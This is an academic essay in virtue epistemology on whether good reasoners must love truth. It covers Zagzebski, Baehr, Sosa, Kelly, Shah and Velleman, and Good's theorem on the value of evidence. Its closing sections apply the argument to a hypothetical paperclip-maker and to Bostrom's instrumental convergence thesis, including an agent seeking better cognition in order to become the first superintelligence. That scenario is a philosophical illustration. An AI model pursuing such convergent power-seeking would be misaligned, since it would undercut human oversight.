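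A responsibilist can answer that the nurse's virtue is moral. Baehr (2023) describes moral virtues as the traits of a good neighbour and intellectual virtues as the traits of a good thinker, and he notes that a good neighbour need not thirst for knowledge. On that division the nurse is a good neighbour. But she is also thinking well when she notices a misplaced decimal point that a tired colleague would miss. A theory that denies her an intellectual virtue because she is motivated by kindness can be consistent, but its requirement about motive excludes a good example of careful thinking.

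### Whether love of truth makes up for ignorance

Ahlstrom-Vij attacks the argument from value more directly, by denying that love of truth has any value of its own. His main target is Zagzebski's claim in *Virtues of the Mind* that the motivation for knowledge has value that doesn't derive from any other good, including knowledge itself.

He asks us to imagine Sandy, who badly wants knowledge and works hard at strategies for getting it. She is terrible at devising them, and her efforts drive her deeper into error. If she had cared less, she would have gone with her gut and been highly reliable, like a tennis player who serves best when she isn't trying to hit an ace. Now Sandy finds all this out and says that she is fine with it, because her motivation makes up for the knowledge she has missed. Ahlstrom-Vij thinks this remark makes no sense. Compare somebody who can have a happy life or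 an autonomous one, but not both, and who chooses happiness. He can regret his lack of autonomy and still sensibly say that at least he is happy, because one intrinsic good can make up for the absence of another. The argument is then short:

1. If motivations were intrinsically valuable, Sandy's remark would make sense.
2. Sandy's remark does not make sense.
3. So motivations are not intrinsically valuable.

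The argument is valid, and Ahlstrom-Vij thinks the second premise should be uncontroversial. He therefore spends most of his effort defending the first against replies Zagzebski might make.

If she says that goods such as knowledge and motivation have intrinsic value only when they occur together, she makes the value of the motive depend on other goods, which she denied. She might instead say that the motive and knowledge are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equal either. Ahlstrom-Vij uses an example from Joseph Raz to show that this doesn't help. A person who could have been equally successful as a lawyer or a clarinettist may be unable to rank the two careers, and can still be content to have missed one because of what the other has given her.

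If the motive is simply worth less than knowledge, Ahlstrom-Vij says, a stronger motive ought eventually to make up the difference. His example is Mandy, who is like Sandy but extremely motivated. She is obsessed with questions so important that answering them correctly would make her a strong candidate for a Nobel Prize, but she never gets anything right. It makes no more sense for Mandy to be content with her motivation than it did for Sandy.

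Perhaps Sandy's remark sounds odd only because of her psychology, since she wants knowledge but has no wish to want it. To rule this out, Ahlstrom-Vij asks us to choose for her between longing for knowledge but failing miserably to get it, and having knowledge without longing for it. He says that if both the longing and the knowledge were intrinsically valuable, we could choose either, but that we should clearly choose the knowledge.

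This last step is too quick. Choosing the knowledge shows that we value it more than the longing, but the longing could still have some value. Suppose a father's anxious love makes him so overbearing that his daughter is miserable. If he learned this and said that his love made up for it, the remark would be as baffling as Sandy's, and we would prefer a happy daughter with a less loving father. But few people would conclude that his love is worth nothing in itself. The remark is baffling because someone who loves his daughter can't accept his own feelings as a substitute for her happiness, just as someone who loves truth can't accept her longing as a substitute for knowing things.

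Mandy's case is meant to rule out this explanation, but it assumes that a motive's value keeps growing with its strength until it outweighs any loss. Doubling the father's devotion wouldn't make up for his daughter's misery. Loving a good thing may have a real but limited value that is always less than the value of the thing itself. If so, the first premise is false, and neither Sandy's case nor Mandy's can show otherwise.

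Another pair of cases from Ahlstrom-Vij holds knowledge fixed, so that it can't outweigh the motive. Suppose we could give Sandy the same knowledge with or without the motive. Ahlstrom-Vij admits some pull towards including the motive, but distrusts that intuition because of a more extreme version in which Sandy knows everything either way. There, he thinks, we may choose either option, so the motive adds no value. If someone objects that this only sets one intuition against another, he replies that we should then prefer the theory that needs fewer fundamental values.

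It isn't obvious that we should be indifferent to whether an omniscient Sandy loves truth. The case gives her a motive to pursue knowledge, which is useless to someone who already knows everything, so indifference to that motive is weak evidence about love of truth. A fairer comparison would be between an omniscient Sandy who respects truth, as even an all-knowing mind can, and one who would swap a painful fact for a pleasant delusion. Most people would probably choose the first, but Ahlstrom-Vij could reply that they do so because respect for truth keeps her knowledge safe.

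Suppose also that nothing will ever tempt either of the omniscient Sandys, and that only one of them treasures what she knows. We may still slightly prefer her, but that preference could be left over from ordinary life, where people who treasure the truth do end up with more of it. Ahlstrom-Vij could say the same about his less extreme pair, because the motivated Sandy will probably know more next year. That explanation supports his view better than the appeal to simplicity, which can only break a tie. His conclusion may well be right, but someone who still feels a difference between the two omniscient Sandys hasn't made a mistake.

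Ahlstrom-Vij thinks Sandy also refutes Baehr's more modest view, on which loving knowledge is good because knowledge is good. Baehr can say that Sandy stops being virtuous once she learns how unreliable she is, because he requires a virtuous person to have good reason to trust her methods. That requirement also excludes a fortune-teller who sincerely seeks knowledge in a crystal ball. Ahlstrom-Vij answers that Sandy would lose her virtue but keep her motive, and the value was supposed to lie in the motive. But Baehr's account fits the father's case well, because a love that gets its value from its object can't be expected to replace that object.

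### Sosa's three doubts

Sosa's reliabilism has more room for character than it once did. In Brogaard's account, Sosa's lowest grade of knowledge requires only a true belief produced by reliable faculties. A higher grade, knowing full well, also requires the thinker to judge competently whether she is likely to be right. Someone who sees a shape on the road at dusk can know full well that it is a car, but she should suspend judgment about whether it is black, because dark blue cars look black in that light. Judging when not to trust her eyes is an achievement of the whole person.

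In *Judgment and Agency* (2015), Sosa says that responsible and reliable virtue has the main role in answering epistemology's central questions, but he does not give that role to familiar traits such as open-mindedness and intellectual courage. Baehr (2016), in *Responsibilist Virtues and the ‘Charmed Inner Circle’ of Traditional Epistemology*, identifies three reasons for leaving them out and argues that none of them is good.

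One objection to responsibilism is that it makes knowledge depend too heavily on motive. People can know that the lights have gone out, for example, without any love of knowledge. *Motivated Cognition in Perception, Memory and Testimony* defends responsibilism against this objection with research on attention, which suggests that epistemic motivations play a part even in seeing and remembering. But wanting to see whether the kettle has boiled is also an epistemic motivation, and it doesn't involve valuing truth for its own sake.

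Sosa could also count character traits as intellectual virtues without requiring love of truth. According to *Bad Judgement*, Baehr has argued that carefulness and diligence help people reach the truth in just the way reliabilists specify. Sosa accepted this only in part, allowing that some competences of the whole agent are virtues. In *Replies to comments on Judgment and Agency*, Sosa (2017) welcomed Baehr's remark that other philosophers, including Zagzebski, had adopted reliabilism about intellectual virtues. If character traits count as virtues on reliabilist grounds, having them does not require loving truth.

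Sosa's second reason is that the responsibilist virtues are quasi-ethical, which would make them a topic for moral philosophy. Baehr can answer with his contrast between neighbours and thinkers, since a person can have the traits of a good thinker without those of a good neighbour.

A remaining doubt is that character virtues only put a person in a position to know. Open-mindedness gets a juror to listen to the last witness, but her hearing, memory and reasoning then produce the knowledge. Baehr had already replied to a version of this doubt in *Character Virtues, Epistemic Agency, and Reflective Knowledge* (2015), where he argued that Sosa should treat character virtues as part of what makes up knowledge, not merely as enablers of it. This is plausible in harder cases. If the juror works out who is lying by patiently comparing six statements and resisting the version she first believed,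 it would be strange to say that her patience only put her in a position to know. But the same patience could come from a fear of convicting the wrong man. Even if Baehr is right, he has shown only that knowledge can consist partly in good habits of thought, whatever their motive.

Brogaard goes further than Baehr, arguing that Sosa has to accept that knowing full well involves a truth-directed motive. Sosa himself says something similar, that a judgment must aim both at truth and at reaching it through competence and not just luck. If so, anyone who judges has this aim. But the strategic lawyer can have it without valuing truth for its own sake, as with the motive that Greco requires.

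### Love of truth without good reasoning

Crerar concludes that intellectual vice is compatible with a love of truth, using more familiar examples than Sandy. One is Galileo, whose sense of superiority, in Roberts and Wood's account, led him to ignore scientists he could have learned from and to overrate his arguments for a sun-centred system. Another is Dave, an invented politician with an expensive education who thinks that only people with degrees who argue dispassionately are worth hearing. When he considers a policy that would harm a marginalised group, he discounts what its members say about the damage and listens to his advisers. We can suppose that he truly wants to know what the policy will do, and that he ignores the people affected because he thinks this will get him a better answer.

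Tanesini (2018) disagrees in *Epistemic Vice and Motivation*. She thinks every vice of intellectual character contains a motive to turn away from something epistemically good, such as other people's discoveries or the careful weighing of evidence. She compares Galileo with a figure she calls Copernicus, who honestly but mistakenly believes that he is cleverer than those around him. Copernicus also gives other people's views too little credit, but he is misguided rather than arrogant. Galileo is arrogant because he enjoys his superiority and wants to keep others down. He would be bitterly disappointed if somebody else discovered the truth first, which suggests that he doesn't want it for its own sake.

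Tanesini admits that this looks like a stalemate, since each side can fill in the details of a sketchily described character to suit itself. She further argues that to accuse someone of a vice is to explain their conduct by an underlying motive. Othello's reason for killing Desdemona is her supposed infidelity. His jealousy isn't his reason, but it explains why he believes she was unfaithful. Similarly, Galileo takes himself to act from love of truth, while envy and a wish to think well of himself explain what he does. Tanesini thinks an accusation of vice is fair only if the underlying motive is bad.

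That reading suits Galileo better than Dave, whom she doesn't discuss. Dave's upbringing gave him a false idea of what a reliable person sounds like, and that seems enough to explain his behaviour without secret hostility to knowledge. We can still blame him, because he had every opportunity to learn better. Crerar says people earn blame for negligence and culpable ignorance as well as for bad motives, which makes blame easier to earn than praise.

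Both sides of the debate about vice accept that someone can love truth and still reason badly. Tanesini's Copernicus has good motives but dismisses criticism that he ought to consider. In another of her examples, adapted from Montmarquet, Gail knows that she is gullible, and to avoid false beliefs she trains herself to resist objections until she ignores the good ones too. Tanesini doubts that Gail has a vice, at least until closing her mind becomes an end in itself, but Gail will miss many truths in the meantime. Good reasoning takes judgment and skill as well as a good motive.

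Cases of indifference to truth don't show that intellectual virtue requires loving truth for its own sake. Crerar's example is Oblomov, the nobleman in Ivan Goncharov's novel who spends much of the story in bed and can't decide what to think about first. Crerar sees him as indifferent to knowledge, while Tanesini sees an active aversion to effort. But Oblomov wants hardly anything else either, so he has no practical reason to find things out. The strategic lawyer searches the archive because she wants an acquittal.

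### From virtue to capability

If love of truth is part of what "virtue" means, a reasoner who doesn't love truth lacks virtue by definition, but it doesn't follow that it reasons less capably. The selfish donor earns no praise, but his money buys as many blankets as anyone else's. The strategic lawyer's motive affects which questions she asks more than how well she can answer them. She would leave the documents unread after the verdict, although she could read them as shrewdly as her colleague.

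A chemist who never wonders about an odd result is a worse chemist, which might suggest that curiosity is part of ability, since choosing good questions is a large part of it. But a chemist can also investigate an odd result for the sake of a patent. The objection is stronger for a mind that can't tell in advance which odd results will prove useful. Even then, it would show that curiosity is useful to such minds because of their limits, not that it is part of the meaning of "virtue".

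Much of the remaining dispute is over terminology. According to Brogaard, Zagzebski complains that sight and memory can possess a virtue without being virtues, as a knife can be sharp without being sharpness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the reliabilist reply that Aristotle himself seems to have thought of intellectual virtues as powers for reaching truth, not as good character traits. Brogaard's account of Aristotle partly supports this reply. She describes his intellectual virtues, which include deductive reason, craft skill and practical wisdom, as reliable tendencies to reach the truth in some discipline. There are similar disputes within the camps. Matthews (2025) asks whether a theory that puts virtuous acts before virtuous traits deserves the name "responsibilist" as much as the traditional view does. Crerar's thesis suggests resolving the dispute by treating reliabilism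 and responsibilism as different projects. Reliabilists want to explain knowledge, and responsibilists are more interested in what it is to be a good thinker.

Choosing a word doesn't settle, however, whether love of truth has value of its own, or whether people can keep up careful thinking for decades without it. A responsibilist can add that the word marks an important difference. If we know that a colleague loves truth, we can predict that she will keep checking her results after the grant runs out, and we can't predict that of someone equally able who wanted only the grant. This is a good reason to have a word for the trait, and to hire people who have it. But the two colleagues have the same abilities and differ only in what they will do with them.

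To show that every capable reasoner loves truth, a responsibilist would have to show that loving truth is part of something every capable reasoner needs. Carefulness and diligence won't work, because they can come from kindness, fear or ambition. Judgment and belief look more promising, since the strategic lawyer needs them to plan a cross-examination.

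## Whether having beliefs already commits a mind to truth

Many philosophers think that belief by its nature aims at truth. If so, love of truth as a trait of character may be optional, but some commitment to truth comes with having a mind that can plan at all. The argument is short:

1. Every capable reasoner has beliefs.
2. Belief by its nature aims at truth.
3. So every capable reasoner has truth as an aim.

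Nobody could predict or plan without something like beliefs, so the argument depends on what "aims" means.

### Tracking truth, being correct and wanting truth

The phrase "beliefs aim at truth" comes from Bernard Williams's essay "Deciding to Believe" (1973). He used it to summarize several connected facts: we assess beliefs as true or false, to believe something is to believe that it is true, and a person who says she believes it's raining normally claims that it is raining. He also used it to explain why people can't believe things at will. If someone could give herself a belief whether or not it was true, and knew this, she couldn't regard the result as a belief, because a belief is supposed to represent how things are.

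According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief*, later philosophers use the phrase "belief aims at truth" for a single feature that sets belief apart from other attitudes. Believing that snow is black is defective in a way that imagining it is not. Some philosophers mean that belief tracks truth, because the processes that form and revise beliefs respond to evidence. Others mean that truth is the standard of correctness for belief, so that a false belief is a mistake whatever the believer cares about. The phrase could also mean that the believer wants the truth, and only this could amount to valuing truth for its own sake. Tracking doesn't require wanting, since a thermometer tracks the temperature without wanting anything. Neither does a standard of correctness, since a word is misspelt even if the writer doesn't care about spelling.

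David Velleman's account, published in 2000, is mostly about how beliefs track the truth. He uses "acceptance" for any attitude of regarding something as true, including assuming and imagining as well as believing. To believe something, he says, is to accept it with the aim of accepting it only if it is true. Sometimes the person intends this, and otherwise her cognitive systems regulate what she accepts without her intending it. He also hoped to derive the standard of correctness for belief from this aim, just as the goal of a game determines what counts as winning.

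Shah and Velleman (2005), in *Doxastic Deliberation*, gave up deriving belief's standard of correctness from its aim. They argue that belief can't require a literal aim, because many beliefs come from perception. Someone who looks up and sees the bus coming forms a belief without pursuing anything. If "aim" covers any mechanism that tracks truth, then perceptual beliefs have an aim, but the standard of correctness doesn't follow from it. How a mechanism regulates an attitude needn't determine how the attitude ought to turn out. So they hold that the concept of belief includes both truth-tracking and, independently, a standard of correctness.

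Shah and Velleman argue for the standard of truth from the way people make up their minds. Someone who wonders whether to believe that the corner bakery has closed will ask whether it has closed, not whether the belief would be pleasant. If she wonders whether to assume that it has closed, while planning tomorrow's breakfast, she can also consider how useful the assumption would be. The fact that beliefs respond to evidence doesn't explain this difference by itself. Wishful thinking influences some beliefs, so an attitude can be a belief even if it responds rather weakly to evidence. But if belief required only a weak response, a person making up her mind could let her wishes count for something. A requirement strict enough to exclude wishes would imply that wishful beliefs aren't beliefs. Shah and Velleman conclude that anyone who thinks of an attitude as a belief already holds it to the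 standard of truth, which is why nothing else bears on her question. Wishes can still affect beliefs that she forms without thinking about them as beliefs.

Ralph Wedgwood also explains the aim of belief as correctness. In "The Aim of Belief" (2002), he treats the aim as a metaphor for a basic norm, that a belief is correct if and only if it is true, and uses this norm to explain others, such as the norm that beliefs should be rational. Both halves of Shah and Velleman's view have critics. In *There Are No Norms of Belief* (2013), Papineau denies that belief has any special norms and traces every valid prescription about what to believe to more general values, such as moral or personal ones. In *Fictional Persuasion, Transparency, and the Aim of Belief*, Sullivan-Bissett and Bortolotti use psychological research to argue that some beliefs are a problem for the view that belief must aim at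 truth. Suppose a reader finishes a thriller with a new belief about how a poison works, having never asked whether the author did any research. Nothing in her seems to have been aiming at truth, although her belief might still track truth weakly, since she would probably drop it if a chemist corrected her.

Even if the standard of correctness is real, it demands little. Shah and Velleman describe it as forbidding false beliefs and permitting true ones without requiring them, so nobody has to acquire every true belief she could. The strategic lawyer who leaves the documents unread after the verdict therefore does nothing wrong as a believer.

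Shah and Velleman come closest to attributing a desire for truth to believers in their treatment of judgment. Telling oneself that the witness was at home counts as a judgment, and not as a story or a conjecture, only if one is trying to get the answer right. They also think that a person who holds her own belief to the standard of truth accepts a norm, and that accepting a norm is a desire-like state that disposes her to follow it. So a reflective thinker has some desire concerning truth whenever she makes up her mind. But like the aim that Sosa finds in every judgment, this desire may be instrumental, and it concerns only the question she is trying to settle. Toddlers and animals lack it. Shah and Velleman count them as believers, but ones who don't know that they have beliefs.

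None of these accounts implies that every believer values truth as an end. Velleman and Shah support the claim that belief tracks truth, and Wedgwood and Shah support the claim that truth is the standard of correctness for belief. Any desire they invoke is the ordinary wish to get a particular answer right.

### Kelly's indifferent believer

Perhaps the commitment to truth comes from being rational, not merely from having beliefs, since a creature can manage its beliefs badly. Many philosophers hold that believing rationally is a good means to one's cognitive goals, usually believing truths and avoiding falsehoods. W. V. Quine, quoted in Brössel, Eder and Huber's *Evidential Support and Instrumental Rationality*, compared this part of epistemology to engineering and called it "the technology of truth-seeking". On this instrumentalist view, a person has reason to believe what her evidence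 supports because she has the goal of truth, just as she has reason to raise her hand because she has the goal of asking a question. A reasoner without the goal of truth would have no such reason, so every rational believer would have to want truth.

Thomas Kelly's "Epistemic Rationality as Instrumental Rationality" (2003) is the best-known attack on this view. Kelly says he doesn't care at all whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed. He doesn't prefer a true belief about it to no belief, or even to a false one, and none of his other goals depends on the answer. But if he comes across strong evidence that Russell was left-handed, he has strong reason to believe it. He would have the same reason if he had looked for the evidence because he wanted to know, so his reasons to believe don't depend on his goals.

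*Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011), a handout for a philosophy seminar, sets out this argument and the replies to it. It includes another of Kelly's examples, in which he wants to avoid learning the ending of a film he hasn't seen. If a stranger in the queue tells him the ending, he has excellent reason to believe the stranger and good reason to be annoyed.

The film is the weaker example. Brössel and colleagues answer that someone who avoids spoilers does want the truth about the ending, and has just chosen an entertaining way of learning it. An instrumentalist could also say that this person wants the truth but wants the suspense more. Neither answer works for Russell's left hand, because Kelly has no competing goal there and is simply not interested.

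An instrumentalist might argue that if beliefs aim at truth, Kelly acquires the aim of believing the truth about Russell as soon as he has a belief about him. Kelly has two answers. First, he has reason to believe what the evidence shows even before he forms any belief on the matter. Second, the aim of a belief isn't necessarily an aim of the believer. The aim of any heart is to pump blood, and Kelly has a heart, but it doesn't follow that he aims to have a heart that pumps blood. Most people do want their hearts to work because they want to live, but a heart beats just as well in someone who no longer wants it to.

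Kelly's cases concern particular subjects, and he presumably cares about the truth on plenty of others. But if evidence gives him reasons for beliefs about Russell regardless of his goals, it should do the same on every other subject. A reasoner could then believe exactly what its evidence supported about everything, and be fully rational in its beliefs, without caring about truth as an end. It would need something to make it respond to its reasons, but tracking could do that without any wish for truth. The strategic lawyer is already close to this when she hears a remark in the corridor that has no bearing on her cases and believes it because the speaker is reliable.

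### Whether the instrumentalists can answer

Instrumentalists disagree about which ends rational beliefs serve. Some say epistemic ends, such as having true beliefs. Kopec (2018), in *A pluralistic account of epistemic rationality*, defends a broader version of this view with various epistemic goals. Others say any ends a person has, including money and comfort. Only the epistemic version could require a rational believer to want truth. If any end will do, a wish for an acquittal can give the strategic lawyer all the reasons she needs.

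Adam Leite defended instrumentalism by separating what the evidence supports from what a person has reason to believe. He thinks it isn't irrational to ignore the many strongly supported propositions that aren't worth attention. Kelly replied that it sounds paradoxical to say one has overwhelming evidence for something but no reason to think it true. Brössel and colleagues try to accommodate both views by comparing evidence with financial reasons. If buying a lottery ticket would maximise a person's expected gain, there is a financial reason to buy it, even if she doesn't care about money. Similarly, if there is evidence about whether Russell was left-handed, there is a reason for anyone to believe conditional on the goal of truth, but it becomes Kelly's own reason only if he has that goal. Brössel and colleagues think denying that there is a reason sounds paradoxical because truth is the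 default goal of belief, and people assume others share it unless something suggests otherwise.

This is a good explanation of the paradox. But it counts a belief as epistemically rational if the belief would serve the goal of truth, even when the believer doesn't have that goal, which is very nearly what Kelly wanted. The drawback shows in Brössel and colleagues' own example of a man who has strong evidence that his wife is unfaithful, but loves her so much that believing she is faithful would best serve his goals. They say that his evidence supports the painful belief, but that given his actual goals he has no reason to hold it.

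Instrumentalists who allow any end can try to show that true beliefs always serve some end. Hilary Kornblith argues that people must weigh costs and benefits whatever their goals, even when choosing between two toasters, and that they need accurate beliefs to do it. Mark Schroeder applies the point to trivia. Mary wants new shoes and has no interest in how many moons Jupiter has, but an error about the moons might lead to further errors that eventually make the shoes harder to get. The chance of this is minute, however, so it should give her only a minute reason to believe the truth about the moons, whereas a look in an astronomy textbook gives her a very strong one. *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity* presents a similar difficulty for the idea that each true belief has some value in itself. The value of a true belief about the size of a ball of dust would be tiny, but people often have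 strong reasons for beliefs of that sort.

Willoughby (2022), in *Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism*, thinks that instrumentalists should stop trying to find a reason to follow the norms of good belief in every case. He lists six overlapping ways in which following them is useful. Doing so gives people accurate pictures of the world, which may matter later if not now. It keeps them in practice for when the stakes are high, makes them worthy of trust and easier to live with, and lets them contribute to groups that are trying to learn things. He compares good belief with health. A person who has never thought about her health still has reason to eat vegetables, because being healthy helps with almost everything else she wants. Parents can treat health as always good for their children, and they will rarely go wrong. Similarly, people treat evidence as if it always gave them reasons, because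 it nearly always does.

This may be the best instrumentalist account of why people care so much about evidence. It doesn't refute Kelly, since it grants that evidence sometimes gives a person no reason to believe, which Kelly finds incredible. If an instrumentalist accepts this implication, the remaining dispute is about how much to trust judgments about very unusual cases.

Other instrumentalists, including Christopher Cowie and Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen, appeal to the aims a person ought to have rather than the ones they actually have. According to Steglich-Petersen, evidence by itself only permits belief. A gardener who has evidence that his lawn treatment harms the environment ought to believe it, because he has practical reason to find out whether it does. Nobody has much reason to find out whether Russell was left-handed, so Kelly does nothing seriously wrong if he forms no belief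 about it. That seems right about someone who doesn't bother with the question, but less right about someone who has taken in the evidence that Russell was left-handed and believes that he was right-handed.

According to Müller and Díaz in *Normativity in cases of Epistemic Indifference*, Michelle Dyke answers that the aims belong to a community. Groups can have aims, including epistemic ones, and they adopt standards of belief that help achieve them. A member then has reason to believe what the standards require, whether or not she cares about the subject. Kelly's indifference to Russell would no longer matter, because his community wants people to believe what the evidence shows.

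Dyke's theory gives the verdict Kelly wants in his own cases, but it makes that verdict depend on having a community. Suppose the last survivor of a shipwreck no longer belongs to any group with aims, and she finds a diary that proves Russell was left-handed. The diary seems to give her as much reason to believe this as it would have in Cambridge. It is also unclear why a group's aims should give reasons to a member who doesn't share them. Willoughby rejects the theory overall and keeps only the point that some people want to further the goals of their communities. Even if Dyke is right, her view doesn't support the claim that a rational believer must love truth, because the aim belongs to the community and a member may have no interest in truth.

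Müller and Díaz tested these ideas in two studies of people without philosophical training. In one story, Nancy has no desire to know the official beverage of Delaware, but a very reliable friend grabs her by the shoulders and tells her that it is milk. Participants generally agreed with Kelly that Nancy ought to believe it. But a significant number had trouble accepting Kelly's premise that the belief serves no purpose for her. This weakens the support for him, because people who think the belief serves some purpose may think she should hold it for that reason. People who said Nancy ought to believe it also tended to endorse some of the instrumentalists' explanations, particularly the appeal to aims that a person should have. This correlation can't show which judgment came first, since people may decide that Nancy should believe it and then conclude that she should care.

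The epistemic version of instrumentalism therefore fails in Kelly's cases unless it drops the requirement that the believer has the epistemic goal. The version that allows any end handles ordinary cases better than odd ones, and it does not require a love of truth.

### When truth gets in the way of a goal

Tracking truth can frustrate a practical goal. Kelly (2002), in *The Rationality of Belief and Some Other Propositional Attitudes*, describes an athlete who would perform better if she were optimistic but has overwhelming evidence that she will do badly. She can't become optimistic just because it would help. Kelly remarks that her rationality seems to be part of her problem. But it hinders her as a weak ankle would, and she needn't have a second goal that competes with winning. Without such a goal, if a hypnotist offered to make her confident, she would have only the fee and the risk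 of misjudging her pace to weigh against the offer. An athlete who loved truth would also have to weigh the self-deception.

A rational believer can often get the belief she wants without deceiving herself. In an example Kelly borrows from Richard Feldman, someone will win a large sum if she comes to believe that the lights are on in her office. She can walk over and switch them on. A parent who can't sleep for worry can phone to check that a child has arrived, and will usually get the belief he hoped for.

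Kelly generalises this. A perfectly rational believer could choose what to investigate by how much she would benefit from the resulting beliefs. She would keep investigating when the evidence was unwelcome, hoping it would change, and stop when it was welcome. Over the years her beliefs would lean towards those that suited her, though she always believed exactly what her evidence supported. The strategic lawyer could adopt this policy whenever it was useful, but the curious lawyer would hate it.

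Practical goals can also determine when a person stops checking. Shah and Velleman note that someone who accepts that a predator is in the shadows may have practical reason to treat the matter as settled, because more checking would be dangerous if she is right and running away would do little harm if she is wrong. By contrast, a mathematician who thinks he has proved Goldbach's conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, has practical reason to keep calling it a suspicion.

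So having beliefs commits a mind to truth only in a narrow way. A reasoner has to respond to evidence well enough to have beliefs, and a capable one has to respond much better on whatever matters to its plans. When it asks whether something is true, it can't settle the question by how useful an answer would be. A paperclip maker, for example, would have to accept bad news about its iron supply. But having beliefs doesn't require it to ask about things that don't matter to its plans, to keep investigating once it knows what it needs, or to give up any paperclips to know more.

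## Why an ideal reasoner can seek knowledge only as a means

A reasoner can respond well to the evidence it encounters and still never look for any. Responding well to evidence explains why the strategic lawyer believes a remark she overhears in the corridor, but not why she spends her weekends in the archive. She goes there because she expects it to help her win more cases. Decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, generalizes her reason. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, under certain conditions, an agent never expects to do worse by its own goals if it looks at free evidence before it acts.

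### Good's theorem

Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, which Torsell (2024) sets out in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* using Ayer's example of a racehorse called Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride, and another given many other facts about the race. Some philosophers thought of probability as a logical relation between a statement and the evidence for it, and on their view both probabilities are correct, each relative to its own evidence. Ayer asked why, in that case, anyone should prefer to bet using the better-informed probability.

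Good's answer was that a better-informed bettor expects to do better. He considered an agent that has a probability for each hypothesis about the world and a utility for each outcome, a number measuring how much it wants that outcome. The agent picks the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities the act might bring, weighted by their probabilities. Before it picks, it may make an observation without giving anything up. It then updates by conditionalization, so its new probability for a hypothesis is the probability it previously gave that hypothesis on the supposition that the observation would come out this way.

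Write P(*e*) for the probability of a result *e*, and V(*a*, *e*) for the expected utility of an act *a* once the agent has seen *e*. Good's inequality is:

Σₑ P(*e*) maxₐ V(*a*, *e*) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ P(*e*) V(*a*, *e*)

The left side is the value of looking first, when the agent can pick a different act for each result. The right side is the value of acting now, when it has to pick one act for all of them. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes this as comparing an average of maxima with the maximum of an average. The proof is short:

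1. Let *b* be the act that looks best now. After any result *e*, the best act is at least as good as *b*, so maxₐ V(*a*, *e*) ≥ V(*b*, *e*).
2. Multiply both sides by P(*e*) and add up over all the results. The left side becomes the value of looking first.
3. The right side becomes the expected utility of *b* now, because the agent's present probability for each hypothesis is the average of the probabilities it might have after looking.

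An agent that looks at the evidence can still do what it would have done without looking. Looking is strictly better unless a single act would be best whatever the result.

The idea is older than Good's note. Torsell shows that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931, and Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, reports that Frank Ramsey sketched a version in two manuscript pages in the 1920s. None of these arguments requires the agent to be curious. They concern whether to gather evidence, so they don't affect Kelly's point that evidence gives people reasons to believe things they don't care about.

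### What a survey is worth to a paperclip maker

Suppose a machine wants only paperclips, and its utility is the number it makes. It can run an old mill, which will certainly yield 60 clips, or open a mine, which will yield 100 if there is ore and none if there isn't. It thinks the chance of ore is one half, so the mine would yield 50 clips on average. Without more information, it will run the mill.

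Now someone offers the maker a perfect survey of the ground. There is an even chance that the survey will find ore, in which case the maker will open the mine and get 100 clips. Otherwise it will run the mill and get 60. Its expected yield with the survey is ½ × 100 + ½ × 60 = 80 clips, compared with 60 without it. The maker will therefore give up to 20 clips for the survey, although it has no interest in geology for its own sake.

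A less reliable survey is worth less. If the survey is right nine times in ten, the mine's expected yield after a good report is 90 clips, and the maker's overall expected yield is ½ × 90 + ½ × 60 = 75. One time in twenty, this survey will wrongly report ore and the maker will end up with nothing instead of 60. Good proved only that an agent should expect to gain by looking, and it can still be unlucky. If the survey is right just 55% of the time, it is worth nothing, because even after a good report the mine's expected yield is only 55 clips and the maker will run the mill anyway.

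A perfect survey is also worth nothing if the mine could yield at most 50 clips. The mill is then the better choice whatever lies underground, so the maker won't give up a single clip for the survey.

A lover of truth would still look. Suppose a second agent also wants clips, but values knowing what is under the hill as much as it values three clips. It would trade up to 23 clips for the perfect survey when the mine could yield 100, and up to three when the mine could never beat the mill. If the survey can be had for ten clips, both agents buy it in the first case, and nobody could tell from the purchase which of them is curious. They behave differently when the answer is useless, as the two lawyers do when the documents surface after the verdict.

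*Conditionalization, cogency, and cognitive value* (Oddie 1997) describes the same difference in general terms. From a practical point of view, an agent has positive reason to do a free experiment only if some result could change what it does. But if the agent also values its own states of mind, and that value meets a condition Oddie calls cogency, it has reason to do the experiment if some result could change what it thinks. The Brier score, which penalizes inaccurate forecasts, illustrates this. An agent that gives ore a 50% chance expects a penalty of 0.25. After the survey that is right 55% of the time, it will be either 55% or 45% confident and expect a penalty of 0.2475. An agent that cared only about accuracy would therefore want this survey, which has no value to the paperclip maker.

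Myrvold (2010), in *Epistemic Values and the Value of Learning*, reaches a similar result for agents whose epistemic values are stable. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, presents both the practical and the purely epistemic theorems. An agent that wants accurate beliefs can use the epistemic theorem to work out how to get them, but the theorem gives the paperclip maker no reason to want them for their own sake.

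### Knowledge as a means to almost any goal

Good left the agent's goal open, so agents with very different goals can all have reason to seek knowledge. Bostrom argues more broadly, in his instrumental convergence thesis, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means because those means are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Better cognition is one example, since an agent that wants to make paperclips and one that wants to cure malaria would both benefit from understanding chemistry and making fewer reasoning mistakes. He expects better cognition to be very valuable to an agent that has an open-ended goal and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence.

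He doesn't think every agent will always want to know more. An agent with reliable expert advisers may need little knowledge of its own, and knowledge takes time to acquire and space to store. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

Bostrom also describes an agent that might go on investigating forever without loving truth. Its goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications. Each check reduces the chance of a mistake by less than the last, but if checking has no downside and the agent has nothing better to do, it has no reason to stop. So persistence alone doesn't show that a reasoner loves truth. What the reasoner investigates is better evidence, because this agent will never wonder about anything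 that has no bearing on its paperclips.

### Research with no foreseeable use

One objection is that a mind without curiosity would seem to fall behind, because much useful knowledge came from research whose use nobody could foresee. In 1820 Hans Christian Ørsted noticed that an electric current moves a compass needle. A paperclip maker of the time might have seen no use for this in making paperclips and ignored it. A curious mind would have followed it up, and its successors would have had electric motors.

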